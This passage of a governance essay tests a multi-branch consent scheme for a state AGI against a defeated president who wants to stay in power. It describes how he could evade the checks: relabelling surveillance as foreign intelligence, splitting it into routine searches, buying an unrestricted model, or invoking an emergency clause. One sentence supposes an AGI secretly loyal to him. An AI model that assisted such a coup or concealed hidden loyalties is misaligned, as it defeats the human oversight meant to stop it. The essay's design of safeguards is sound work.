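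The other test is a president who has lost an election and wants to stay in office. He asks the AGI to read his opponents' messages, send robots to surround the legislature, and put his orders above the law. All three requests need consent from the other branches as well as his own. Suppose that a legislator from his party consents with probability 50%, the judge with probability 10%, and the opposing party's legislator with probability 1%. He succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.05%. If the opposing legislator's consent weren't required, the probability would be 5%. Requiring consent from separate branches therefore protects much less if one party controls all of them. An opposition with this veto could also block a needed repair to the rules, though the AGI would keep working under the old ones.

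A clever president would disguise those requests. He might call the surveillance foreign intelligence, which would need only two approvals. He might split it into a thousand routine searches that each looked harmless, or have the AGI look for loopholes in election law, which would count as legal research. The scheme needs a rule against partisan use, and someone outside his control has to decide which tier each request belongs to and review the logs for patterns. Even then, he could buy a different model without these limits, unless the law barred the government from running powerful AI outside the scheme. The approvals also wouldn't help if the AGI was secretly loyal to him from the start.

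A president who wanted to stay in power would have his best chance with an emergency clause that suspended the consent rules. Officials would be glad of such a clause during a real attack, but he could invoke it just by declaring an emergency. An exception that covered only defensive and reversible actions would be of little use to him, since he can't surround a legislature by isolating computers. But an attacker will often work through computers inside the country, and disconnecting a television station or a vote-counting office could be either sound network defense or part of a coup. Those actions would have to stay in the top tier even during an attack, and the country would have to accept that some infected machines remained connected until a judge and two legislators approved disconnecting them.
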